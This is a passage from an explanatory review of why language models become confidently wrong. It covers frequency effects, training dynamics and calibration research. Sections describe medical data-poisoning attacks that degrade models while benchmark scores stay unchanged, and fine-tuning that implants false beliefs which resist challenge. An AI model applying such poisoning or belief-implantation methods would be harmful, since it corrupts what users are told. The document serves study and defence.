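Krestnikov first attributed the results to compression. A correct rule gives a short description of thousands of answers, while each random error needs its own description, so a model that stores information efficiently should favor the rule. He ran two experiments to test this and later withdrew both as evidence. In one, he increased the number of false rules and assigned them to problems at random. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47.0% to 79.1%, but the summed share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule had only divided the false probability into smaller pieces.

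The other experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a fixed table to a product. A longer table takes more information to describe, so compression should favor the truth more as the table grows. At 86 million parameters, increasing the table from 1 entry to 64 raised the correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus from 55.6% to 71.8%. Its share against all the errors the table could produce fell slightly, to 51.3%. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over the entries, and this uncertainty looks like a preference for truth when the correct solution is compared with only one error.

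The one-entry version is an exception to the main result. Its rule is coherent, yet the correct solution scored above 50% at every size. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication in the solution, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

A further experiment suggests that the predictability of the errors is the factor that matters. It kept the same set of about 17.5 possible wrong answers per problem and changed only how they were chosen for the corpus. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% when the choice was random and 43.4% when it depended on one visible digit of the problem. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. The gap between random and easily predicted errors persisted up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the shares were 56.6% and 43.7%, respectively.

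The correct answer still had a 65.1% share against the specific wrong answer that the digit selected, so the 43.4% share doesn't mean that the false answer won. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may have differed in how well they learned arithmetic. The experiment shows that the correct answer's share falls when errors are predictable, but not that those errors become more likely than the correct answer.

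In all the experiments above, true and false text were equally common. When coherent errors instead made up 60% of the text, the models favored the false solution on 72% of problems, and at 80% they favored it on 90%. When random errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the correct solution still kept a 36.1% share, well above the 20% that frequency matching predicts. These results are based on relative answer probabilities, and Krestnikov didn't measure semantic or stated confidence. A model that splits its probability almost evenly between a true rule and a false one is not confident in either, so coherence alone doesn't produce a confident error. The falsehood also has to be more common than the truth, at least in the contexts where the model repeats it.

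### Misconceptions in ordinary text

Common misconceptions meet both conditions, since many people repeat them in the same form. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) built TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tried was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Frequency matching may explain this, since a larger model imitates its training text more closely, including the myths. However, the researchers selected many questions because GPT-3 had failed them, so the scores exaggerate how often models of the time repeated myths in general. The scores also don't measure how confident the models were in their false answers.

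Newer models do much better. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a score of about 85 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, when it rewrote its answers using retrieved documents. This score can't be compared directly with the early results because it doesn't test memory alone. Pretraining may still teach myths that later training or the retrieved documents then correct.

### Misinformation on narrow subjects

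Frequency matching applies to each question separately, so a falsehood can be very rare in the corpus as a whole and still make up most of the text on its subject. Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus of one billion, or 0.001%, repeat a false answer to a question. If only 5,000 others answer it correctly, two thirds of the relevant documents are wrong.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much medical misinformation it takes to affect a model. They simulated an attack on a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US government patient-safety service AHRQ PSNet. The technology news site TechSpot reports that the dataset was The Pile and that the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the information on one of three medical topics with generated falsehoods. The resulting models made more false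 statements on the chosen topic and more harmful statements on medical topics that the researchers had not altered.

They then lowered the amount of misinformation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that at 0.001% of the training data, harmful responses to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. TechSpot instead reports that over 7% of answers at this level contained incorrect information. That figure is harder to interpret because it includes errors that a model trained on the original data would also have made.

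Frequency matching doesn't easily explain the effect on other topics. Replacing 1% of the text on one subject should make about 1% of the answers on that subject false without affecting other subjects. The model may have learned to produce a kind of medical writing in which claims tend to be false, and then sometimes written that way on other subjects. The published counts of harmful or incorrect answers don't test this explanation or show how confident the models were. Most answers were still correct, so the experiment is better evidence that small amounts of bad text cause errors than that they cause confident errors.

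Alber and colleagues also tried a remedy that checks a model's output against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, although about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. The check relies on knowledge from outside the corpus. A filter that looks for disagreement between documents would miss coordinated falsehoods such as Krestnikov's coherent errors, which never disagree with each other.

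### How firmly models hold false facts

A model might repeat a falsehood from its training text but abandon it as soon as someone objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *Believe It or Not*. They further trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model, on 40,000 generated documents that all assumed one false claim was true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 claims, ranging from plausible technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

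After training, the model used most of the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. For example, to test whether it would apply the claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, the researchers asked for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. When they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, its support for the claims fell only slightly. In a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions, it usually kept its position and often argued back.

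Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and tried four ways of extending its reasoning. None of these consistently weakened the claims either. In one example, the model wrote that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

Models held a false claim much less firmly when it was in the prompt. They often used the claim in related tasks but gave it up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an intermediate approach, which trains a model to accept any facts in a marked part of the prompt. The trained model held those facts more firmly than an ordinary prompted model did, but still gave them up after repeated objections in a conversation.

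The new documents didn't simply replace the frequencies the model had learned in pretraining, and strong evidence from pretraining still limited their effect. The inverse cube law influenced the model's answers to physics problems, but the model could still identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated it. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model gave to the false option predicted how strongly the model adopted the claim, explaining around 60% of the variation on most measures.

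Slocum and colleagues mainly measured the share of a model's responses that fitted the false claim, as judged by another model. This resembles semantic confidence, although it covers different questions rather than repeated answers to one question. They discarded ambiguous responses, which could make the tested model look more certain than it was. They didn't ask it to state its confidence.

The training data was also far more one-sided than a normal corpus, where myths appear alongside corrections and most text is about something else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that using fewer documents, or adding more unrelated text, weakened the internal traces of an implanted claim and affected how much the model endorsed it. The experiments show how firm a false belief can become, but they don't measure how often ordinary web text produces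 one that firm.

### Can a model discount unreliable sources?

In the derivation, the text contained no hints about which answer would follow. Real documents do contain hints, such as a website's name or the writing style. A model that uses these hints can match the frequency of each answer within each type of source.

Suppose 40 encyclopedia pages give the correct answer to a question and 60 forum posts repeat a myth. After text that reads like the forum, the best prediction is the myth, with a probability near 100%. After encyclopedic text, the best prediction is the correct answer. If the model treats a bare question as 75% likely to come from an encyclopedia, it gives the myth a probability of 25%, even though 60% of the documents repeat it. Cues about the source can therefore protect a model from common falsehoods, but they can also make it nearly certain of a falsehood when the prompt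 resembles a bad source.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that models learn to track truth because false statements tend to appear together. In a collection of annotated news articles, about 2.1% of event mentions were labeled "certainly false", and two mentions from the same article both had this label twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, since the label typically marks events that an article says didn't happen, and a truthful article can contain several.

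They then built an artificial corpus in which each example stated two facts, such as France's capital and Churchill's nationality. Either both were correct or both were random. A model that uses the first fact to judge whether the example is truthful can predict the second one better. If a share ρ of the examples is truthful and there are many possible answers, this lowers the loss on the second fact by

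−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The benefit is greatest, at 0.69, when half the examples are truthful. A one-layer transformer first memorized the facts and then, more slowly, learned to separate true examples from false ones. It gave the correct second answer a high probability after a true first fact, but spread probability much more evenly across answers after a false one.

In this corpus, a false context makes the model less confident rather than confidently wrong, because the false answers are random. Ravfogel and colleagues also define the true answer as the one that appears most often for its subject. A model that learned to identify truth by frequency would have no way to recognize a myth that appears more often than the truth, and might even become more confident in the myth when other widely repeated claims precede it.

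A model might also learn less from sources that have been wrong before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using made-up aliases for famous people. Some training sentences defined an alias, for example by stating that "xyz" meant Cleopatra, and each began with one of two random strings that served as source names. Separate questions and answers about the aliases always agreed with one source and contradicted the other. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases from both sources, without questions and answers to reveal which were right.

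The model answered questions about the new aliases better when the aliases came from the source that had been reliable. The aliases were random strings with no prior meaning, so the difference must have come from how reliable each source had been. But the effect was small, and it first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. The model also learned some statements from the unreliable source, even though they made its predictions during training slightly worse. In one test, it learned more from a source it had never seen than from the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why.

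Slocum and colleagues found little effect when they changed only how credible a source looked. They rewrote their false documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model accepted the claims to about the same extent in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language did reduce acceptance on some tests. The small effect of apparent credibility is compatible with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result, because in their experiment other training text provided evidence of each source's reliability. In Slocum and colleagues' false documents, every source supported the same claim, so giving one source more weight than another made no difference to the model's prediction.

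Models do respond to source information in a prompt, but inconsistently. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), characteristics of the source affected which of two conflicting documents a model followed, but models' stated preferences differed significantly from their behavior. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models adopted a wrong hint from a source with a stated reliability. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, Gemma's adoption rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, while GPT-5.4's changed little.

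A model can respond to a stated reliability figure without using it correctly. If a source answers a four-option question correctly with probability r, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, the model should multiply the odds of the option the source names by 3r/(1 − r). A source that is right 25% of the time should therefore have no effect, and one that is never right should rule out the option it names. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that versions of Gemma and Qwen substantially raised the named option's probability in both cases. Asking a model to judge its sources first may not help much. When *ConflictScore* added this step before gpt-oss-20b rewrote its TruthfulQA answers, the score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

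## When and where do confident errors form during pretraining?

The previous section showed that when a question recurs often enough in training, the model's probabilities come to match the text. The derivation doesn't describe how those probabilities change during training. Early in pretraining, a model can predict what kind of answer a question needs but not which answer is right, so it spreads its probability over many candidates. Confident errors appear later, when the model begins to recall particular facts, and they can appear even if every training sentence is true.

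### From general patterns to particular facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked this process in a transformer with 44 million parameters, small enough to train many times. They invented 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. They generated biographies by filling in sentence templates and shuffling the sentences. The model trained on about 32 different biographies of each person.

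Every template gives the person's name and the kind of attribute before the value, so predicting the value tests recall. For each person, the researchers reserved 5 of each attribute's 25 templates for testing, so the model couldn't pass by memorizing sentences.

They compared its loss with a *no-knowledge baseline*, the lowest average loss possible for a model that knows nothing about individuals. If there are 200 equally common universities, such a model gives each a probability of 0.5%, and its loss is ln 200, or 5.30. A lower loss means the model has learned something about who attended which university.

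Training went through three phases. In the first, very short phase, the model learned the possible values of each attribute and their frequencies, and its loss fell to the baseline. In the second, the loss plateaued there for a long time, with accuracy near zero. In the third, the model learned to associate people with their attributes, and the loss fell below the baseline. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. The same three phases appeared in models with up to 400 million parameters, and in one that replaced attention with a different architecture.

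During the plateau, the model resembles the even guesser from the town example. Nearly all its answers are wrong, but it isn't confident in any of them.

### What the model learns during the plateau

The model's attention patterns change during the plateau, even though the loss barely does. Attention moves information between positions in the text in a transformer, and an attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position draws on earlier ones. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, appear to store most of the facts. To recall someone's university, the model has to combine the tokens of the name, look up the name in the feed-forward layers, and carry the result to the position just before the answer.

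Zucchet and colleagues tested whether attention was slowing the model's learning. They saved copies of a reference model at different points in training, then trained a new model from the same initial parameters, replacing its attention patterns with those of a saved copy. The new model generally learned faster when the patterns came from later in the reference model's plateau, and it had no plateau when they came from after it.

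Attention patterns from the first 500 to 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the model attends mostly to the words that indicate the attribute, such as "holds a degree in", and little to the name. It can learn the general statistics this way, but a prediction error at the answer has little effect on the parameters that process the name, which are the ones that need to change.

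The swap is strong evidence that attention patterns limit how fast this model learns facts. The evidence for the exact circuit is weaker. Attention from the answer position to the name increased during the plateau, as the explanation predicts, but Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their analysis is correlational.

### Confident guesses about people the model has never seen

The most important result comes from 16,000 other people whose biographies the researchers kept out of training. Their attributes were random, so their names gave no clue to the answers, and a well-calibrated model's loss would have stayed at the no-knowledge baseline. Instead, the loss on these people rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau, just as the model began to recall the people in its training data.

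A loss above the baseline indicates misplaced confidence. Suppose the model gives one randomly chosen university a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 199. Its average loss is about 7.6, compared with 5.30 for an even guess. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence discussed in the previous section.

The model was still less confident about people absent from its training data than about those in it. Its most likely token had a lower average probability, and its predictions had higher entropy. A developer could use confidence to detect some of these errors. These measurements all use token probabilities, so they concern answer probability. Zucchet and colleagues did not measure semantic or stated confidence.

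Learning about some people can make a model overconfident about others, plausibly because a model that has learned to look up names will do so with any name, and an unfamiliar name may partly match several stored ones. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that storing more names in a memory of the same size would bring them closer together and make the problem worse, but they leave this to future work.

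The closed population might also contribute. Unlike the missing birthdays in the town example, the 16,000 unseen people never appear in new training text, so the loss doesn't penalize false certainty about them. But the results were much the same when the researchers gradually added people during training, so the closed population probably isn't the main cause.

### Adding new people after pretraining

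Zucchet and colleagues next fine-tuned the trained model on biographies of new people. Within the first few hundred steps, it lost much of its ability to recall facts about the original 64,000 people. It learned very little about the new people in those steps, but did learn about them with longer training. The model initially forgot more old facts when there were more new people.

Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data, known as replay, helped the model recover some of the lost facts but didn't prevent the early collapse.

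The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the model could still look up names the same way. The researchers reproduced the main effects in a small network without attention, which suggests that new facts overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers. A later section covers this form of interference in chat models.

Fine-tuning on people who were rare in pretraining, but not new, caused no such collapse. In a separate run, it raised accuracy on 120,000 of these people from about 50% to nearly 70%. How well fine-tuning adds facts about a person therefore depends heavily on whether that person appeared in pretraining.

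### How unequal frequency creates errors from true data

That run began with a deliberately unequal population of 128,000 people, in which 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as everyone else. By the end of pretraining, the model was confident and correct about the celebrities but answered only about half the questions about the others correctly. The others had each appeared in about 11 biographies, so these errors aren't the singleton problem from the theorem.

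Unequal frequency can also help, because a model can learn how to look up names from a few people who appear often. This shortens the plateau, although the model then learns the rare people more slowly. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by training first on a subset of people and then on everyone equally. In one run with 128,000 people, this schedule reached about 95% accuracy.

Natural text mentions a few people very often and most people rarely. A model trained on it may therefore learn to look up names while it still knows little about most people. The result for unseen people suggests that confident errors would be common in this state.

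A model can also recall a common fact in place of a rare one with similar wording. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) gives an example from its fine-tuning data. Five statements about different events each begin with the question of where the event took place and end with the answer "Dubai". A sixth begins with the same question, describes a company's decision to move its headquarters, and ends with "Istanbul". When asked about the sixth event, a model may answer "Dubai".

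Frequency matching explains how confident this error could be. For the Istanbul event, a model that used the event description would give Istanbul a probability near 100%. A model that responded only to the shared question would give Dubai a probability of 5/6, or 83%, for all six events. With 100 Dubai events for each Istanbul event, that model would give the false answer a probability of 99%, although every training statement was true.

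Zhang and colleagues measure the effect with a relative hallucination rate:

R = HR / RR

RR is the rate at which the model answers "Dubai" for Dubai events, and HR is the rate at which it wrongly answers "Dubai" for Istanbul events. If RR is 90% and HR is 45%, R is 0.5. A model that ignores the event descriptions has an R of 1, because it answers "Dubai" equally often for both kinds of event.

They propose that R depends on three quantities:

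- Relative popularity, P, is the number of statements with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one. In the example, P is 5.
- Relative length, L, compares the length of the prompt with the part that distinguishes it. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" separates the question from one about a famous politician, so L is 7/1, or 7.
- Model size, S, is the number of parameters.

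As each quantity varies with the other two fixed, R follows a logarithm:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c), R(L) = β log(L/L_c), R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The remaining symbols are constants fitted to the data. Under this law, raising P from 5 to 10 increases R by as much as raising P from 50 to 100. The law can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without bound, while a model has little reason to answer "Dubai" more often for Istanbul events than for Dubai ones.

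To find the law, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, with P and L ranging up to 100. They then fine-tuned models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on invented facts about times, places, logic and other subjects. The law from the random sequences predicted the fine-tuned models' error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%.

This is good evidence for the effects of popularity and length in controlled data. The evidence for the claim about size is weaker. The larger models came from different families than the smaller ones, so size wasn't the only thing that changed, and the training sets were tiny for models with billions of parameters. R also counts wrong answers without measuring the probability the model assigned to each one.

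The evidence from ordinary pretraining consists of a few examples. Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo-7B, whose training corpus is public, who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, and the model named Albert Einstein. They counted 11,365 mentions of the affirmative version in the corpus and 7,265 of the negative one. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but answered 50% when a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead".

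Their remedy, called CoDA, works while the model writes and needs no further training. It removes words from the prompt one at a time to find those that the model is neglecting, then favors answers that become more likely when the words are present. The main score for an answer y is

log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the neglected words)

Suppose the model gives Dubai a probability of 70% with the event description and 83% without it, and gives Istanbul 30% and 17%. CoDA scores Dubai at −0.17 and Istanbul at 0.57, so it chooses Istanbul even though the model gives Dubai the higher probability. On Zhang and colleagues' synthetic test, CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 20.8% to 46.8%. It can help only when the neglected words still have some influence on the model's probabilities.

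### When the prompt rules out the familiar answer

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, develop a similar idea for choices between two answers. In one example, the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Hu and colleagues explain that text usually associates short distances with walking, and that this association outweighs the purpose of the trip.

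One analysis treats the model's choice as a form of Bayesian inference, with training frequencies as the prior. The odds of the wrong answer equal the ratio of the wrong association's frequency to the right one's, multiplied by the ratio of how strongly each association supports its own answer. The main theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two associations, which excludes most of the effect of the evidence from the start. A more general version lets the evidence shift the odds by a limited factor. If the wrong association is 90 times as common and the prompt favors the right one by 10 to 1, the odds still favor the wrong answer by 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

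But a statement that rules out an answer should outweigh any prior. The theory therefore describes what happens if a model underweights such a statement, but doesn't explain why it would.

To look for such errors, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out. Without web access, the error rate ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. More reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but slightly increased Gemini's. Models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts (discussed in a later section).

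When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors and the worst had a 3.4% error rate. On this test, then, the models nearly always followed evidence that was stated in full in the prompt. The errors mostly arose when a model had to recall the deciding fact.

A second test, closer to the car wash example, has 500 everyday questions in which the prompt contains the deciding constraint but a familiar association suggests the wrong answer. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Hu and colleagues wrote the questions to mislead models, so these rates don't show how often such errors happen in normal use.

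Neither test establishes that training frequency is the cause, because the models' training data isn't public. Hu and colleagues checked whether the errors simply favored more famous scientists, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views, page length and links. They found the reverse. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning made errors on 8.2% of questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and on 13.5% otherwise. They conclude that the relevant frequency is how often a particular association appears, such as a scientist with an award, but they couldn't measure it.

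Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (*LMEnt*, 2025) could measure such frequencies because they trained their own models on English Wikipedia and labeled each mention of a person, place or organization. They gave a one-billion-parameter model a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". Early in training, the model copied the false answer 58% to 78% of the time. Later it copied the false answer less often, especially when the subject and the true answer had appeared together in many training steps.

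In this test the familiar answer is the true one, so resisting the prompt is useful, but the same tendency would cause an error if the prompt were right. Simple competition between frequencies doesn't fully explain the results, because the model was less likely to answer Rome if France and Rome had often appeared together, when a strong association between them should have had the opposite effect.

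Hu and colleagues measured confidence in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the scientist questions, semantic entropy separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.528, barely above chance. Its wrong answers varied about as much as its right ones, and the researchers describe the failures as often confident. A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles reached 0.987, so outside evidence could identify errors that the model's own uncertainty could not.

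### Answers based on sentence patterns

A model can also associate a type of answer with the grammar of a question. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this by fine-tuning OLMo-2, a family of pretrained open models, on facts from Wikipedia. They wrote all the facts of one kind, such as the country a place is in, with the same sequence of parts of speech, and used a different sequence for facts of another kind, such as a work's genre.

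The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern from another subject. Some wrong answers fit the borrowed pattern. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "province" instead of "Spain" when Catalonia appeared in a pattern that the training data had used for categories.

This shows that the models learned to use grammar as a cue, but "province" is hardly a false answer. Shaib and colleagues deliberately made the wording neutral. A typical sentence described only a fundamental association between two things, so its grammatical pattern was the main clue to which association it meant.

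In an MIT News article, Adam Zewe reports that models often gave the expected answer even when the question was complete nonsense, such as answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" But in the controlled experiment, accuracy on sentences of random words was only 7% to 28%. Accuracy was much higher on prompts with words of opposite meaning, at 90% or more in the familiar pattern, but some of those prompts still implied a connection, such as one saying that the two things "lack a superficial detachment".

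Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they hadn't fine-tuned. On a task that asks whether a message is positive, negative or neutral, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 69% in familiar patterns and 36% in unfamiliar ones. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, so any model that is sensitive to phrasing would tend to do worse on the unfamiliar patterns, whether or not grammar was the reason.

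The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the models were confident in their wrong answers. They do suggest varying the sentence patterns in each subject's training examples as a precaution.

### Do real models develop in the same way?

Unlike the names in the synthetic biographies, real names often carry information about a person's country or generation, so even general statistics can make a model confident in one answer. A model trained on real text also learns thousands of skills at once. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that each skill has its own plateau, which a single loss curve for the whole corpus could hide.

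The overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues found seems to conflict with evidence that base models are well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in semantic confidence at every size they tested, including models with under a billion parameters. The two results are compatible if calibration depends on how familiar the questions are. Nakkiran and colleagues averaged over sets of ordinary questions, many of them about things the training text covers, while Zucchet and colleagues looked only at people absent from it. Overconfidence on a small group of unfamiliar questions might hardly affect the average.

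Another synthetic experiment supports this reading. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on text from artificial grammars and found that calibration error fell during pretraining. The test text came from the same grammars as the training text, so the models were not tested on unfamiliar subjects, where they could have been overconfident.

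Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, show how it learns from natural text over time. Gottesman and colleagues saved one every 1,000 steps for models with 170 million to one billion parameters. They compared checkpoints of the largest model 20,000 steps apart and found that it kept both learning and forgetting facts. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times within an interval, and learned 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. It learned different kinds of facts at different times, and learned the most overall in the last interval.

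This looks less orderly than the three phases and closer to what Chang and colleagues found in a 2024 study of a large model. Each time a fact appeared in training, the model gave it a slightly higher probability, and the gain then faded until the fact appeared again. Zucchet and colleagues, who discuss that study, saw faster forgetting, probably because they changed the training data more abruptly.

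The checkpoints also complicate the claim that larger models overshadow more. Because Gottesman and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, they could isolate the effect of size. Larger models recalled common facts better but did hardly any better on rare ones, so the gap between the two grew with size. This gap doesn't show that rare facts became harder to recall, which the law of overshadowing would predict.

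In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) examined 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, mostly from pretraining. They tested each of 230 facts in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice, and treated a fact as learned in a format when the correct answer's first token was probable enough. If a model stored each fact once, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also be available in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the fact wasn't available by the expected checkpoint. The rate for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%.

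Zucchet and colleagues tested recall only by having their model complete sentences, so their estimate of when it learned a fact may apply only to that format. At a given checkpoint, a real model can recall a fact in one format but not yet in another.

Gottesman and colleagues scored only whether answers were right, and Elhelo and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct answer. Neither study shows how confident the models were when they were wrong. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) comes closer. Its results suggest that later checkpoints contain more internal features that a small added module can use to estimate confidence. That fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that a model is less confident about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones, but it doesn't establish when a model trained on natural text becomes confident in false answers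 about unfamiliar people.

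## Why does optimisation concentrate probability on one answer, even a wrong one?

Frequency matching describes where a model's probabilities settle when the same question recurs with different answers. But much training text gives only one answer to a question. Each training step on that answer raises its probability, whether or not it is true, and greater confidence always lowers the loss further.

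### Repeated steps on one example

For a single example whose label is y, the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits is

L = −ln p(y) = −z(y) + ln Σ e^z(j)

The slope of the second term with respect to the logit of answer i is e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j), which is just p(i). The first term contributes −1 if i is the label and nothing otherwise. The slope of the loss is therefore

∂L/∂z(i) = p(i) − y(i)

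where y(i) is 1 for the label and 0 for every other answer. In the first section's example, the model gave Sydney a probability of 0.705, Canberra 0.260 and Melbourne 0.035. If the text continues with "Sydney", the slopes are −0.295, 0.260 and 0.035. A training step moves each logit against its slope, so Sydney's rises and the other two fall.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the training example gives the false one. The false answer starts with a probability of 10%. If each step changes each logit by 0.05 times its slope, the false answer's probability grows as follows.

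| Steps (approximate) | Probability of the false label | Slope on its logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −0.9 | 2.303 |
| 30 | 50% | −0.5 | 0.693 |
| 130 | 90% | −0.1 | 0.105 |
| 1,060 | 99% | −0.01 | 0.010 |
| 10,100 | 99.9% | −0.001 | 0.001 |

The slope shrinks as the probability approaches one, but it never reaches zero. Going from 90% to 99% takes about seven times as many steps as reaching 90% did. A real training step changes the model's parameters rather than its logits, and other examples change the same parameters in between, so the table shows only what this example would do on its own.

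### Conflicting labels and isolated ones

Examples with a different answer can stop the growth. If a sentence continues with Canberra 70 times out of 100 and with Sydney the other 30, the opposing updates balance when the model gives Canberra a probability of 70%, matching its frequency in the data. Canberra's logit is then 0.85 above Sydney's, and it stays there with further training.

This balance holds only if the model can't distinguish the copies. If each copy follows a different headline, a model with enough capacity can learn which headlines precede "Sydney" and predict it with near certainty in those 30 documents, while predicting "Canberra" in the other 70. The average loss then falls from 0.611 to almost zero. The training loss doesn't determine how this model answers the question without a headline, because the data contains no such example.

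If only one document mentions a fact and gets it wrong, no other training text contradicts the error. Suppose the only page about a minor poet gives her birth year as 1873 instead of 1837. Each repetition of that page in training raises the probability of 1873, and with enough repetitions the model will be nearly certain of it. The model has learned exactly what its text contained, whereas the singleton theorem in an earlier section concerns facts that a model never saw and has to guess.

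### Why the logits keep growing

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved how logistic regression behaves over very long training. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds the results and chooses between two labels by the sign of the sum. A dataset is separable if some set of weights classifies every example correctly.

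Doubling such a set of weights doubles the margin by which each example falls on the correct side, which lowers the loss on every example, so no finite weights minimise the loss. Soudry and colleagues show that gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The table above shows the same logarithmic growth. In its last three rows, each roughly tenfold increase in steps widens the gap between the two logits by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

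Data can be separable even when its labels are false. If a dataset has at least as many features as examples, and no example is a weighted sum of the others, there are weights that fit any given set of labels, even a random one. By the theorem, confidence in the false labels then also grows without limit. But two identical examples with different labels make the data inseparable, which is why the gap between the logits in the Canberra example settles at a finite value.

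The theorem covers linear classifiers and, under restrictive conditions, the training of one layer of a deep network. Language model training updates all layers and stops after a limited number of steps, so the theorem doesn't determine how confident the model will become. Developers also often use weight decay, which penalizes large weights so that the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights.

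The result explains how a classifier can become worse calibrated without making more mistakes. When a new example falls on the wrong side of the decision boundary, growing weights increase the model's confidence in the wrong label. The loss on that example rises with the logarithm of training time, even if the boundary never moves. Soudry and colleagues note that continued training can improve a classifier even while its validation loss increases.

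### Common patterns come before isolated errors

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on a dataset in which every label was random. The networks learned to reproduce nearly all the labels, which they could only have done by memorizing them, since the labels followed no rule. Arpit and colleagues found in the same year that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize noise. As a result, a network first predicts the true label for many mislabeled examples and only later learns the wrong one, as Liu and colleagues described in 2020. They proved that both phases occur even in simple linear models.

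Suppose 99 similar examples have the correct label and one has a wrong label, with four possible answers that start out equally likely. Each example's gradient initially pushes its own label up with a force of 0.75, so the total push toward the correct answer is 99 times as strong as the push toward the wrong one. Once the model assigns 99% probability to the correct answer in all 100 cases, each correctly labeled example pushes with a force of only 0.01. Their total is 0.99, which equals the force of the mislabeled example pushing back.

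If the model can't distinguish the mislabeled example from the other 99, learning stops at this balance. But the example usually has a distinctive detail, such as an odd background in a photograph or a rare name in a sentence. The model can use that detail to lower its loss on the one example without raising it on the others.

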